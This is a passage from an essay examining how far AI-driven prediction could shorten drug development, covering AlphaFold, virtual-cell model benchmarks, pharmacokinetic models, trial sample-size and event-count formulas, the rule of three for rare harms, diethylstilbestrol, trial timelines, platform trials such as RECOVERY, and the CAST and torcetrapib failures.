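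Physical simulation can fold some proteins. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw used an Anton supercomputer to fold twelve small, fast-folding ones, but this took enormous computing power even though each chain had 80 or fewer amino acids. AlphaFold instead learned to predict structures from about 170,000 examples in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had filled over five decades, mostly by X-ray measurements. It also gets clues about a protein's shape by comparing its sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation that spoils the fit often survives only if a second mutation repairs it.

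Transformer, a publication that covers AI, cautions that AlphaFold depended on generations of biologists taking pictures of real proteins, and that no comparable data bank exists for cancer. Reis-Filho and Chang, writing about what AI would need to make biomedical discoveries, likewise call protein structure the one area of biology where the data and the tests already existed. Both are right about the history, but AlphaFold is also one of the best examples of unused evidence. The archive and the sequences were open to everyone, yet no human had predicted protein shapes from them nearly as well. For medicine, the hard question is which other problems already have such an archive.

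Companies now use such predictions to design drugs. The predictions are a real help in making a molecule that fits its target, but much less help in choosing the right target.

### Predicting what a cell will do

In 2012 a group at Stanford published the first computer model of a whole organism, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. The model covers all of the bacterium's genes, of which there are only 525, with 28 linked sub-models of processes such as copying DNA and making proteins. Simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as a real division, so computing time was not a great obstacle. It was harder to supply the numbers, and the group took more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. The finished model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene about 79% of the time. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.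 *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a review of the field, says that models of this kind were held back by incomplete observation, the labour of finding the parameters, fragile assumptions and poor transfer from one kind of cell to another.

Most recent "virtual cell" models learn from experiments, as AlphaFold did, rather than modeling the cell's mechanisms. In a typical experiment, researchers turn one gene down in many cells and measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. A model trained on such results has to predict what will happen with a gene or kind of cell that the experiments did not cover. Researchers first train some models on data from many millions of untreated cells.

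Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven of these models against simple methods. One test used data from an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The simple method predicted the effect of each pair by adding the measured effects of its two genes, and all seven models had substantially larger errors. Adding works well because only about 4% of the measured changes differed detectably from the sum. Biologists would most like to predict these exceptions, but no model predicted them better than a baseline that assumes no change at all. For the effect of changing a new single gene, none of the models consistently predicted better than the average of all the effects in the training data.

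A model can also score well without predicting any effect at all. Turning down one gene leaves most of the others nearly unchanged, so a model that always predicts an untreated cell will match the result closely. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of prediction had a correlation above 0.95 with the real result on most of its datasets, yet none of the 13 methods tested carried over consistently to new types of cell. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered drugs as well as genes. For chemical compounds unlike those in the training data, two of the models correctly predicted whether a gene's activity would rise or fall about 81% of the time. One of the two was a simple baseline, and both predicted changes less than 30% as large as the real ones, so a drug developer who relied on them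 would badly underestimate the dose's effect.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, gives a less harsh assessment of the evidence. It notes that the large models do better on the measures used in some newer tests, and it describes the question as open.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual public contest on the same problem. In 2025 it measured the effects of turning down 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, published part of the data and asked entrants to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error, and the winners combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how the company finished 15th with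 a type of model that dates from 1970.

The 2026 contest was harder. Teams received only untreated cells from lines whose responses nobody had published, and had to predict what turning down each of 300 genes would do (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). On the contest's scale, 0 means predicting the average response every time, and 1 means doing as well as a repeat of the real experiment. The median score on the public leaderboard was 0.071 (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, 2026). The winner, a laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina, scored 0.4399 in the final test, and the next two teams scored 0.3348 and 0.3263.

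The best models now beat the simple average by a clear margin, and they do so by relying on experimental data. NetEase's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams all began with the measured effect of the same gene in other cells and adjusted it for the new ones. Of the 300 genes, 277 were already in public data from one much-studied line of leukaemia cells. Illumina (2026) linked its win to its own Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines. The runners-up were two independent researchers with no laboratory, who collected and cleaned 222 public datasets from 128 studies.

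That second place supports the view that useful evidence is going unused, as does Wang and colleagues' own entry. AI agents worked on it for 34 days, with a few short messages a day from a human researcher, and raised its score from 0.104 to 0.234 at a cost of about $7,700. One improvement came when the agents found and added more public datasets. Neither entry shows that anyone can predict a cell's response without measurements of similar responses, and the contest covered only cells in a dish.

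### Where calculation works

Models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug are the great success of calculation in medicine, and they do not follow a single atom. The simplest treats the body as one tank of volume V, from which the liver and kidneys clear the drug from a volume CL every hour. After an injection, the concentration in the blood is:

C(t) = (dose / V) × e^(−(CL/V) × t)

If a drug has a volume of distribution of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 litres an hour, a 100-milligram dose gives a starting concentration of 2 milligrams per litre, which halves every 6.9 hours. If a second drug halves the clearance by blocking the liver enzyme that breaks down the first, the model predicts that the concentration will take twice as long to halve and that regular doses will build up to twice the usual level. A pharmacologist can work this out before anyone has taken the two drugs together.

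More detailed versions, called physiologically based pharmacokinetic models, replace the single tank with the organs and the blood flowing between them. Researchers measure the blood flows in people and how fast liver cells in a dish break down the drug. They generally consider a prediction good if it is within a factor of two of the measured value. The FDA accepts such predictions in place of some studies of drug interactions, and the label of the leukaemia drug ibrutinib has included dosing advice for drug combinations that the company had only simulated. By one well-known industry estimate, poor absorption or clearance accounted for about 40% of failures in human testing in 1991 and about 10% by 2000. Much of that drop came from better laboratory tests, but the models helped companies use them.

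Some organs have yielded too. In 2017 researchers at Oxford and the drug company Janssen simulated the electrical activity of human heart cells for 62 drugs and correctly identified which ones can cause dangerous heart rhythms 89% of the time, against about 75% for tests on rabbit hearts. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin pumps. (Simulated trials, in which AI firms offer to predict how virtual patients would respond to a treatment, attempt a good deal more than this.)

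In all these problems, a few quantities determine the answer, and researchers can measure them in hours or days. A drug that leaves the blood has to go somewhere, so the amounts must add up. If the model is wrong, a blood test or a heart trace shows the error the same day, and the modeller can correct the model and try again.

### The patient over several years

The main obstacle to predicting a drug's effects in a particular patient is missing information, though some of it is easy to get. The painkiller codeine works mainly because a liver enzyme turns it into morphine. Between 5% and 10% of people of European descent have no working copy of the gene for that enzyme and get little relief, but a cheap genetic test can identify them. Grapefruit juice blocks another enzyme and can raise the level of some drugs several times over, but a doctor can ask whether the patient drinks it.

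Other facts exist inside the patient but are almost impossible to measure. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, and about 100 of them carry a mutation that makes them resistant to a new drug. A biopsy of 100,000 cells has only a 1% chance of catching even one. Measuring a cell's contents also usually kills it, as Transformer points out, so nobody can examine a cell fully and then watch what happens to it. The outcome also depends on events after treatment starts, such as an infection in the second year or a decision to stop taking the pills.

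Reis-Filho and Chang describe a case from small-cell lung cancer. The amount of tumour DNA in the blood before treatment did not distinguish patients who would respond to platinum chemotherapy from those who would not. After one cycle of treatment, it had fallen by more than half in every patient who responded, so the useful measurement came only from treating the patients. They also asked teams of AI agents to reconsider 20 major decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. The agents sometimes chose better than the companies had, but in other cases they repeated the original mistake because the evidence that would have corrected it did not exist yet.

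The best argument for optimism seems to me to be that useful prediction rarely needs such detail. Engineers calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any molecules, and two numbers were enough for the drug in the tank. The history of science has many similar examples, and perhaps a much better reasoner would find an equally short description of a tumour or an ageing artery. Short descriptions work when the details average out, as they do for trillions of drug molecules in the blood, but they are less likely to work when a rare detail grows until it decides the outcome, as with the 100 resistant cells.

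Even then, a short description may exist. If the drug kills all but 100 resistant cells, and those double every 60 days, they will number a billion after about 23 doublings, and the tumour will be back to its old size in a little under four years. This one-line calculation needs only the number of resistant cells and how fast they grow during treatment. For a drug that resembles older ones, data from past patients provide reasonable estimates of both. For a drug that attacks tumours in a new way, researchers can get a first guess from cells in a dish, but those cells grow without a blood supply or an immune system. If the true doubling time were 90 days instead of 60, the relapse would come almost two years later.

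## What sets how many patients and years a trial needs?

Nobody can calculate when a particular tumour will return, so researchers have to compare groups of patients. The number of patients they need depends mostly on the size of the drug's effect compared with the ordinary differences between people.

Suppose a new pill lowers blood pressure by an average of 3 millimetres of mercury. The patients' pressures have a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of patients are within 15 of the average. With 25 patients in each group, chance alone will often make the two averages differ by about 4, which could hide the pill's effect or imitate it. With 400 in each group, chance differences are usually about 1, so an effect of 3 can usually be distinguished from chance.

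### The formula for patients

The effect size, d, is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, here 3/15, or 0.2. The standard error is how much chance typically shifts the difference between the two group averages. In units of the standard deviation, it equals √(2/n), with n patients in each group.

To keep to the customary 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers call a result significant only if the gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They also want statistical power of at least 80%, which is the chance that the trial detects an effect of the expected size if the effect is real. About 80% of results land no lower than 0.84 standard errors below the true effect. The true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors:

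d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, urged drug-company statisticians to memorise the formula in the title, which gives the number of patients needed per group. S is the standard deviation of the outcome, and D is the difference between groups that the trial is designed to detect. An effect size (D/S) of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and an effect size of 0.8 requires 25. Because D is squared, a drug with half the effect needs four times as many patients. For 90% power instead of 80%, Lehr replaces the 16 with 21.

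Researchers have to guess d before the trial, and the number of patients they need depends heavily on that guess. *Sample size calculations*, a BMJ article, applied the formula to a set of similar blood-pressure trials. The required size was 75 patients per group using the largest effect among them and 4,624 using the smallest. A reasoner that could predict effects accurately would spare companies many trials that are too small to succeed or far larger than necessary.

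Researchers can also reduce the variation between patients. In a crossover trial, each patient takes both treatments in turn, so differences between people largely cancel out. This works for a stable condition such as high blood pressure, but not when the outcome is death. (Some companies try to get a similar saving by comparing patients with their predicted outcomes.)

### Counting deaths

In a survival trial, the number of deaths matters more than the number of patients. A trial with 10,000 patients and 20 deaths provides little more information about a drug's effect on survival than one with 100 patients and 20 deaths.

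If D patients die in total, split fairly evenly between two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the hazard ratio (HR) is about 2/√D. As before, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors, so:

D = 4 × 2.8² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

If a drug cuts the hazard by 20% (HR = 0.8), researchers need to observe about 630 deaths. If it halves the hazard, they need about 65. The same formula works for other events, such as heart attacks.

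Researchers calculate how many patients a trial needs by dividing the number of events required by the chance that a patient will have one during the trial. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* gives the example of a heart-failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which needs 1,156 deaths or hospital admissions. About 54% of patients would have such an event during follow-up, so the trial would need roughly 2,140 patients.

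Trials of slow diseases need to be long because few patients have an event each year. In the daraxonrasib trial, half of the comparison group died within 6.7 months. With that death rate in the comparison group, a trial of a drug that cuts the hazard by 20% would record 630 deaths if it followed about 780 patients for 18 months each. If only 2% of the comparison group had an event each year, recording 630 events would take about 35,000 patient-years, such as 12,000 people followed for three years.

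Daraxonrasib had a hazard ratio of 0.40, and 37 deaths would have been enough to detect an effect that large. *Phase angle as a prognostic nutritional marker for survival* also gives 37 deaths as the number needed in a study of patients with cancer of the upper throat. The study compared patients with high and low values of an electrical measurement of body tissue, rather than testing a drug, and the researchers expected a 2.5-fold difference in hazard. They calculated that they needed 247 patients and enrolled 380. After five years of follow-up, only 27 had died, 10 fewer than the study needed.

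### Waiting that more patients can shorten

Novo Nordisk's SELECT trial tested whether semaglutide, the company's weight-loss drug, prevents heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Participants were overweight and had cardiovascular disease but not diabetes. Lincoff (2023) describes the trial as event-driven, meaning that it runs until enough events have occurred rather than until a fixed date. The American College of Cardiology's *SELECT* (2023) reports that over an average of 39.8 months, 569 of 8,803 patients on semaglutide had an event, compared with 701 of 8,801 on placebo. The 1,270 events were about twice the 630 needed to detect a 20% cut, so the trial could probably have detected a cut of about 15%.

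Novo Nordisk could have had its answer sooner by enrolling more patients. At the rate seen in SELECT, about 58,000 people would have had 1,270 events in one year. This assumes that the drug works as well in the first year as it does later. The American College of Cardiology reports that the benefit appeared early, so the assumption may be reasonable for semaglutide.

If a drug takes a year to start working, a one-year trial would show no effect, however many people took part. A two-year trial would show about half the eventual effect, so it would need about four times as many events as a trial of a drug that had its full effect from the first day.

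Cost usually limits a trial before the supply of patients does. Teslo puts the cost of the large osteoporosis trials at $500 million to $1 billion each and reports that only two drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development. In theory, a company could replace a four-year trial of 12,000 people with a one-year trial of about 48,000, but it would have to find and pay for four times as many participants.

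Amodei's suggestion of one-year trials seems more plausible under these formulas than Teslo allows. As her argument implies, the formulas don't include confidence that a drug will work, but they do include the size of its effect. If AI designed a heart drug that halved the hazard instead of cutting it by 20%, researchers would need 65 events instead of 630. With a yearly risk of 2% in the comparison group, they could get those events by following about 4,300 people for one year. Drugs that effective are rare, and a new drug often has to improve on treatments that have already lowered the risk. A one-year trial also can't measure effects in the second year.

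### Rare harms

A more effective drug does not make its side effects any easier to find. If a harm affects a fraction p of the people who take a drug, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so researchers need:

n ≈ 3 / p

The rule of three means that researchers must treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. If half of the participants get a placebo, the trial has to enrol about 60,000. In the one-year heart trial above, about 2,150 people would take the drug, and a harm affecting 1 in 1,000 would have roughly a 12% chance of not appearing.

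The rule also works backwards, so after n patients without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to caution surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their first series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

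In their guidance, regulators tell companies to use the rule for harms found only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a harm look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 had the harm, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, even if the true risk is 1 in 50,000.

One case is enough only if doctors recognise it as unusual. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack each year anyway and a drug raises that to 1.1%. The drug harms 1 person in 1,000, and by the rule of three 3,000 people would probably include at least one victim, but nobody could tell which of the 33 or so heart attacks the drug had caused. For outcomes that either happen or don't, Lehr's formula uses the average risk, here 1.05%:

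n = 16 × 0.0105 × 0.9895 / 0.001² ≈ 166,000

A trial would need that many people in each group to detect the increase reliably. A drug that slightly raises the risk of a common disease can therefore harm many people before anyone notices.

### Diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that chemists first made in 1938. Doctors soon began giving it to pregnant women to prevent complications. Four trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that it worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011). Doctors then prescribed it less often but did not stop. In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital noticed several cases of clear-cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina and cervix, in girls and young women.

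In April 1971, Arthur Herbst and his colleagues published eight cases of the cancer in patients aged 15 to 22. Herbst recalls in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* that neither he nor his colleagues had heard of it in people that young. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, while none of the 32 mothers in a comparison group had. Eight cases were enough to make the link clear because the cancer was otherwise almost unknown at that age.

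The DES trials of the 1950s had little chance of finding clear cell adenocarcinoma in the daughters of the women treated. In one trial, reported in 1953 in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?*, W. J. Dieckmann and his colleagues gave DES to 840 women, who would have had about 420 daughters. *Clear Cell Adenocarcinoma of Uterine Cervix* cites a risk of 1.6 per 1,000 exposed daughters by age 39. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter to that age, they would have had only about an even chance of seeing at least one case. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 1,900 daughters for a 95% chance.

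A larger trial could have included enough mothers, but even one with a million would have had to run until their daughters grew up, because the cancers are most common at about age 20. Before then, it might have caught a few unusually early cases. Researchers later found tumours of the reproductive tract in mice exposed to DES before birth. A long animal study might have given a warning, but nobody at the time knew whether to expect the same in people.

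Doctors prescribed DES to between 2 and 4 million women, and its full effect on their daughters' cancer risk is still unknown. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) mentions a second, smaller peak in cases at about age 42. The study compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when doctors were prescribing DES, with women born earlier. At ages 45 to 49, the later group had 186 cases, compared with about 58 predicted from the earlier group's rates. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 16, and the researchers knew only when each woman was born, not whether her mother had taken the drug.

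Much of this harm was avoidable without any knowledge of the cancer. The trials had suggested within a few years that DES did not help, which was a good reason to stop giving it to pregnant women.

### Where the time goes

At a 2025 meeting, Ken Getz of Tufts University presented durations for phase 3 trials from 2021 to 2024. His slides appear in *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025) from CTTI, a partnership that the FDA and Duke University founded to improve trials. He gave the durations in business days, and the last column converts them.

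| Stage | Business days | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up, from final plan to first patient | 207.5 | 9.5 months |
| First patient's first visit to last patient's last visit | 1,112.5 | 4 years 3 months |
| Close-out, until the database is final | 61.5 | 3 months |

The total is about five years and four months. Set-up is nearly all administrative, and so is much of close-out, when staff check and correct the records before the analysis. Eliminating both would save about a year, or a fifth of the total.

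The middle stage combines recruitment and follow-up. An IQVIA executive said trials take an average of 16 months to enrol, which suggests that recruitment may take about a third of this stage, although that average includes other phases. Recruitment is partly administrative, because a hospital cannot enrol anyone until it has signed a contract and an ethics committee has approved the study. A typical late-stage trial has grown from 597 patients at 65 sites in 2015 to 737 patients at 106 sites now, or about seven patients per site. Trials have also become more complicated, with the number of medical procedures in a typical plan rising from 187 to 301 over the same decade. Most phase 3 trials from 2018 to 2021 (82%) had at least one substantial change to the plan after it was approved.

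Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* surveyed eight drug companies about their main cancer trials from 2020 to 2025. In the United States, companies took a median of 124 days to open the first site and another 309 days to open three-quarters of their planned sites. In other regions, the second step took between 34 and 126 days. The companies blamed long budget negotiations, repeated reviews by local committees and staff shortages. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* followed one medical-device trial at four American children's hospitals, which took an average of 64 weeks to go from the company's first contact to the first patient, with contract talks alone averaging 41 weeks.

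In Britain, regulators account for less of the delay than people often assume. National figures from UK Clinical Research Delivery (2026) show that all 65 drug trials approved in March 2026 were decided within 60 days, not counting the time applicants spent answering questions. But of the studies that got regulatory approval in October 2025 and later opened, only 49% opened within 60 days of approval. British trials are still starting sooner than they used to. For company-funded drug trials, the median time from application to first participant fell from 169 days in mid-2024 to 122 a year later. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Time to approve UK clinical trials has more than halved, says MHRA* reports that the regulator partly credits its new AI tools for faster approvals. Administrative delays can clearly be shortened, and how much further reform could shorten them is partly a political question.

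### Looking before the end

Researchers can shorten follow-up by analysing the results before the planned end. An independent committee usually does this so that the doctors treating patients do not learn which group is doing better.

Extra looks at the data raise the risk of a false success, just as extra outcomes do. If researchers tested a useless drug at five evenly spaced points and applied the usual 5% threshold each time, that risk would rise to about 14%. They therefore set a much stricter threshold for early looks. In one common scheme with a single early look halfway through the trial, the early result must be at least 2.8 standard errors from zero, and the final result at least 1.98.

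How much time an interim look saves depends on the drug. Suppose researchers plan a trial to run until 630 deaths, expecting the drug to cut the hazard by 20%, and analyze the data after 315. The trial has about a 21% chance of stopping early if the drug works as expected, and about an 88% chance if it cuts the hazard by 36%. Interim looks are therefore most useful when a drug works much better than expected, or when it plainly doesn't work and the committee stops the trial. Stopping early also leaves less evidence about rare and delayed harms, and trials that stop early for success tend to exaggerate the benefit, because they are more likely to stop when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

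An interim look is the simplest kind of adaptive design, in which researchers change a trial while it is running according to rules they set beforehand. They might start with four doses and drop the two least effective, or enrol more patients if outcomes vary more than they expected. Some adaptive trials combine phases 2 and 3, which removes the months companies normally spend setting up a second trial.

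### Shared platforms

A platform trial tests several treatments at once against a single control group, and researchers can add or remove treatments during the trial. With 400 patients per group, testing four drugs takes 3,200 patients in separate trials but 2,000 with a shared control group. The hospitals also sign their contracts once instead of four times. But publishing the result for one drug reveals how the control group is doing while the other comparisons are still running, a problem that *Impact of Information Leakage in Platform Trials With Survival Endpoints* examines.

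The best-known example is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. It began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that the first patients joined on March 19, 2020, and that the trial had enrolled 11,303 people at 176 hospitals by June 8. On June 16 the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. It cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

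The researchers kept the work for hospital staff to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this approach to ISIS-2, a heart-attack trial from the 1980s that busy hospitals could fit into their everyday work. RECOVERY had few entry rules and no placebo, and its main outcome was whether the patient died. The pandemic also helped in ways that other trials cannot copy. Hospitals were full of suitable patients, and most of those who were going to die did so within the 28 days of follow-up. Doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, so nobody had to begin with phase 1. (High infection rates helped the COVID-19 vaccine trials in a similar way.)

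Platforms are also a good way to find out quickly which treatments do not work. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* reviewed six platforms that together enrolled more than 100,000 patients. Researchers added about 50 treatment arms and stopped more than half. One of the six, REMAP-CAP, has since moved on to studying other diseases. In June 2026, its investigators presented results suggesting that oseltamivir, a standard flu drug, may harm critically ill patients (*Does oseltamivir harm critically ill patients?*, Communicable podcast).

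A heart trial such as SELECT would gain less from RECOVERY's methods. SELECT began on October 24, 2018, according to MedPath's *SELECT*, and Novo Nordisk announced the main result more than four years and nine months later, on August 8, 2023, in *Semaglutide 2.4 mg Reduces the Risk of Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*. At RECOVERY's pace, SELECT would have enrolled all its patients in about four months, but with the same number of patients, it would still have taken about three and a half years to collect 1,270 events.

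## How has good biological reasoning been proved wrong by trials?

Many doctors think they can predict a trial's result without waiting three and a half years for it. They usually rely on an account of how the disease works and what the drug does to it, supported by laboratory results and often by early data from patients. Experts had convincing accounts of this kind for five well-known treatments that later harmed people who took them. How much each case counts against reasoning depends on whether the fact that would have corrected the prediction was unavailable at the time or was already recorded but not used.

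### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack leaves a scar in the heart muscle, and many survivors have premature beats, extra contractions that start in the lower chambers before the next normal beat is due. By the mid-1980s, large studies had found that survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die than other survivors, even when their hearts pumped equally well. Most sudden deaths after a heart attack begin with a disordered rhythm in the same chambers. Several drugs suppress premature beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. In an account for the James Lind Library, the British cardiologist John Hampton recalls that the idea seemed obvious.

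*Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the heart-rhythm drugs encainide or flecainide in April 1989. The FDA had approved them for dangerous or troublesome rhythms, but doctors also gave them to people whose premature beats were harmless in themselves.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which the US government sponsored, tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. Investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats, and found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only those 1,727 entered the randomised comparison between drug and placebo.

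*Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. It takes only about 37 deaths to detect a 2.5-fold increase like this one. Yet *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Pratt and Moye, 1990) notes that the drug companies had records of more than 3,000 earlier patients with no sign of the problem. Without a placebo group, a doctor whose heart patient dies will reasonably blame the heart disease.

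Encainide and flecainide block the channels that let sodium into heart cells, which slows the electrical wave that makes the heart contract. A cell cannot fire again immediately after the wave has passed. During a brief vulnerable period, a stray beat can spread in one direction but not the other, and it may then circle round the heart and start a fatal rhythm. *Proarrhythmic response to sodium channel blockade* (Starmer, Lastra and colleagues, 1991) presents a theoretical model of this process. In the model, blocking the channels suppressed stray beats but lengthened the vulnerable period, so any beat that still got through was more dangerous. The danger appears only when a wave travels through tissue. *Computational Cardiology* describes a later simulation in which flecainide and the older drug lidocaine had similar effects on single cells, but flecainide produced a longer vulnerable period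 in simulated tissue.

Patient records suggest that a loss of blood supply to the heart set off the deaths. Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, counted patients whose first event was chest pain, another heart attack or sudden death, all of which can follow such a loss. There were 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs apparently did not cause more of these events but made them much more likely to be fatal. Experiments on dogs support this explanation. According to Tamargo, Le Heuzey and Mabo (2015), in *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide set off dangerous rhythms at ordinary treatment levels when researchers had just blocked an artery, but it took about 20 times as much in dogs whose heart attack was a few days old.

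Some evidence of harm already existed. In 1980 Hampton's team had tested lorcainide, a drug of the same class, in 95 patients who had just had a heart attack. It reduced serious rhythm disturbances, but 9 of 48 patients on the drug died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The team had chosen heart rhythm as the trial's endpoint and attributed the deaths to chance. Several journals rejected the paper, the manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the result stayed unpublished until 1993.

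Bayes' rule shows how much that small trial was worth. Suppose that on one account lorcainide multiplies deaths by 2.5, as its relatives did in CAST, and that on a rival account it cuts them by a quarter. Each death then has a 71% chance of occurring in the drug group on the first account and a 43% chance on the second. The likelihood ratio for nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo is:

(0.714 / 0.429)⁹ × (0.286 / 0.571) ≈ 50

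Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of benefit should have ended with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of harm. Nobody in 1980 could have made exactly this calculation, because the figure of 2.5 comes from hindsight. Researchers also usually ignored unplanned differences to avoid false alarms, but a difference in deaths deserves more attention than most.

Published data pointed the same way, though less clearly. A 1988 review combined 14 trials of lidocaine and found that the odds of early death were about a third higher on the drug, with a margin of error from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase. A review of hospital trials the next year found a statistically significant increase. *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) argues that attention to such reviews would have prevented many deaths. The reviews do seem to have been a good reason for doctors to stop prescribing the drugs so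 freely. They were weaker evidence of what CAST would find, because hospitals gave lidocaine for a short time around the heart attack, while CAST's patients took different drugs for months.

A better reasoner with access to Hampton's files could therefore have expected harm nine years early, and one without them had good reason for doubt. Experiments on dogs with a freshly blocked artery could have shown the danger within weeks, but the experiments that explained CAST were done after the trial. Only a trial in patients could show how many people would die. Even after CAST had shown the danger, the investigators went on testing a third drug, moricizine, which had looked neutral. They stopped that trial early too, after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in the first two weeks of treatment, compared with 3 of 660 without the drug.

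### Torcetrapib

Pfizer had better evidence for torcetrapib than anyone had for suppressing premature heartbeats. People with more blood cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles have more heart attacks, and people with more in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles have fewer. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL.

Genetic evidence suggested that blocking CETP might prevent cardiovascular disease. *Unravelling HDL* describes population studies in which people with less active versions of the CETP gene had higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease. It also describes a group of unusually long-lived Ashkenazi Jews with one such version. Blocking CETP also protected rabbits' arteries. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* reports that torcetrapib, a CETP blocker, raised HDL cholesterol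 by up to 90% and cut LDL cholesterol by up to 42% in an early study of healthy volunteers.

The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%. But torcetrapib raised the risk of major cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 1.25) and of death from any cause (hazard ratio 1.58). The trial ended early, on December 2, 2006, because of this harm.

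*Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports an absolute difference in deaths of only 0.4 percentage points, or about 30 extra deaths among some 7,500 people on torcetrapib. Researchers need about 150 deaths to detect a 58% increase reliably, according to the formula for survival trials. In a group where only about one person in a hundred died, that takes around 15,000 patients. A trial of 900 people that measured artery thickness had no realistic chance of detecting the increase in deaths.

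One explanation is that torcetrapib did something besides blocking CETP. It raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 millimetres of mercury, and it also raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body keep salt. The drug raised blood pressure in rats too, and rats have no CETP, so the rise in blood pressure cannot come from blocking CETP. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the deaths to such side effects with little qualification.

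The evidence does not justify that much confidence. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose blood pressure rose most had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. But Barter and colleagues found more deaths among patients with a larger fall in potassium, which excess aldosterone would cause. They could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. *High-Density Lipoprotein* adds that a second drug in the class, dalcetrapib, did not raise blood pressure but still failed to reduce cardiovascular deaths. The original theory was therefore probably wrong about the benefit, whatever caused the harm.

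Judging by trials of other drugs, the 5.4-millimetre rise in blood pressure should have increased the number of heart attacks and strokes by about 13%. Doctors had already brought most participants' LDL cholesterol below 100 milligrams per decilitre, and cutting it by another quarter should have prevented up to 15% of those events. Someone who knew both figures and assumed no benefit from the higher HDL would have predicted almost no difference between the groups. That forecast would have been much better than Pfizer's and might have saved the company the cost of the trial, but it would not have included the deaths.

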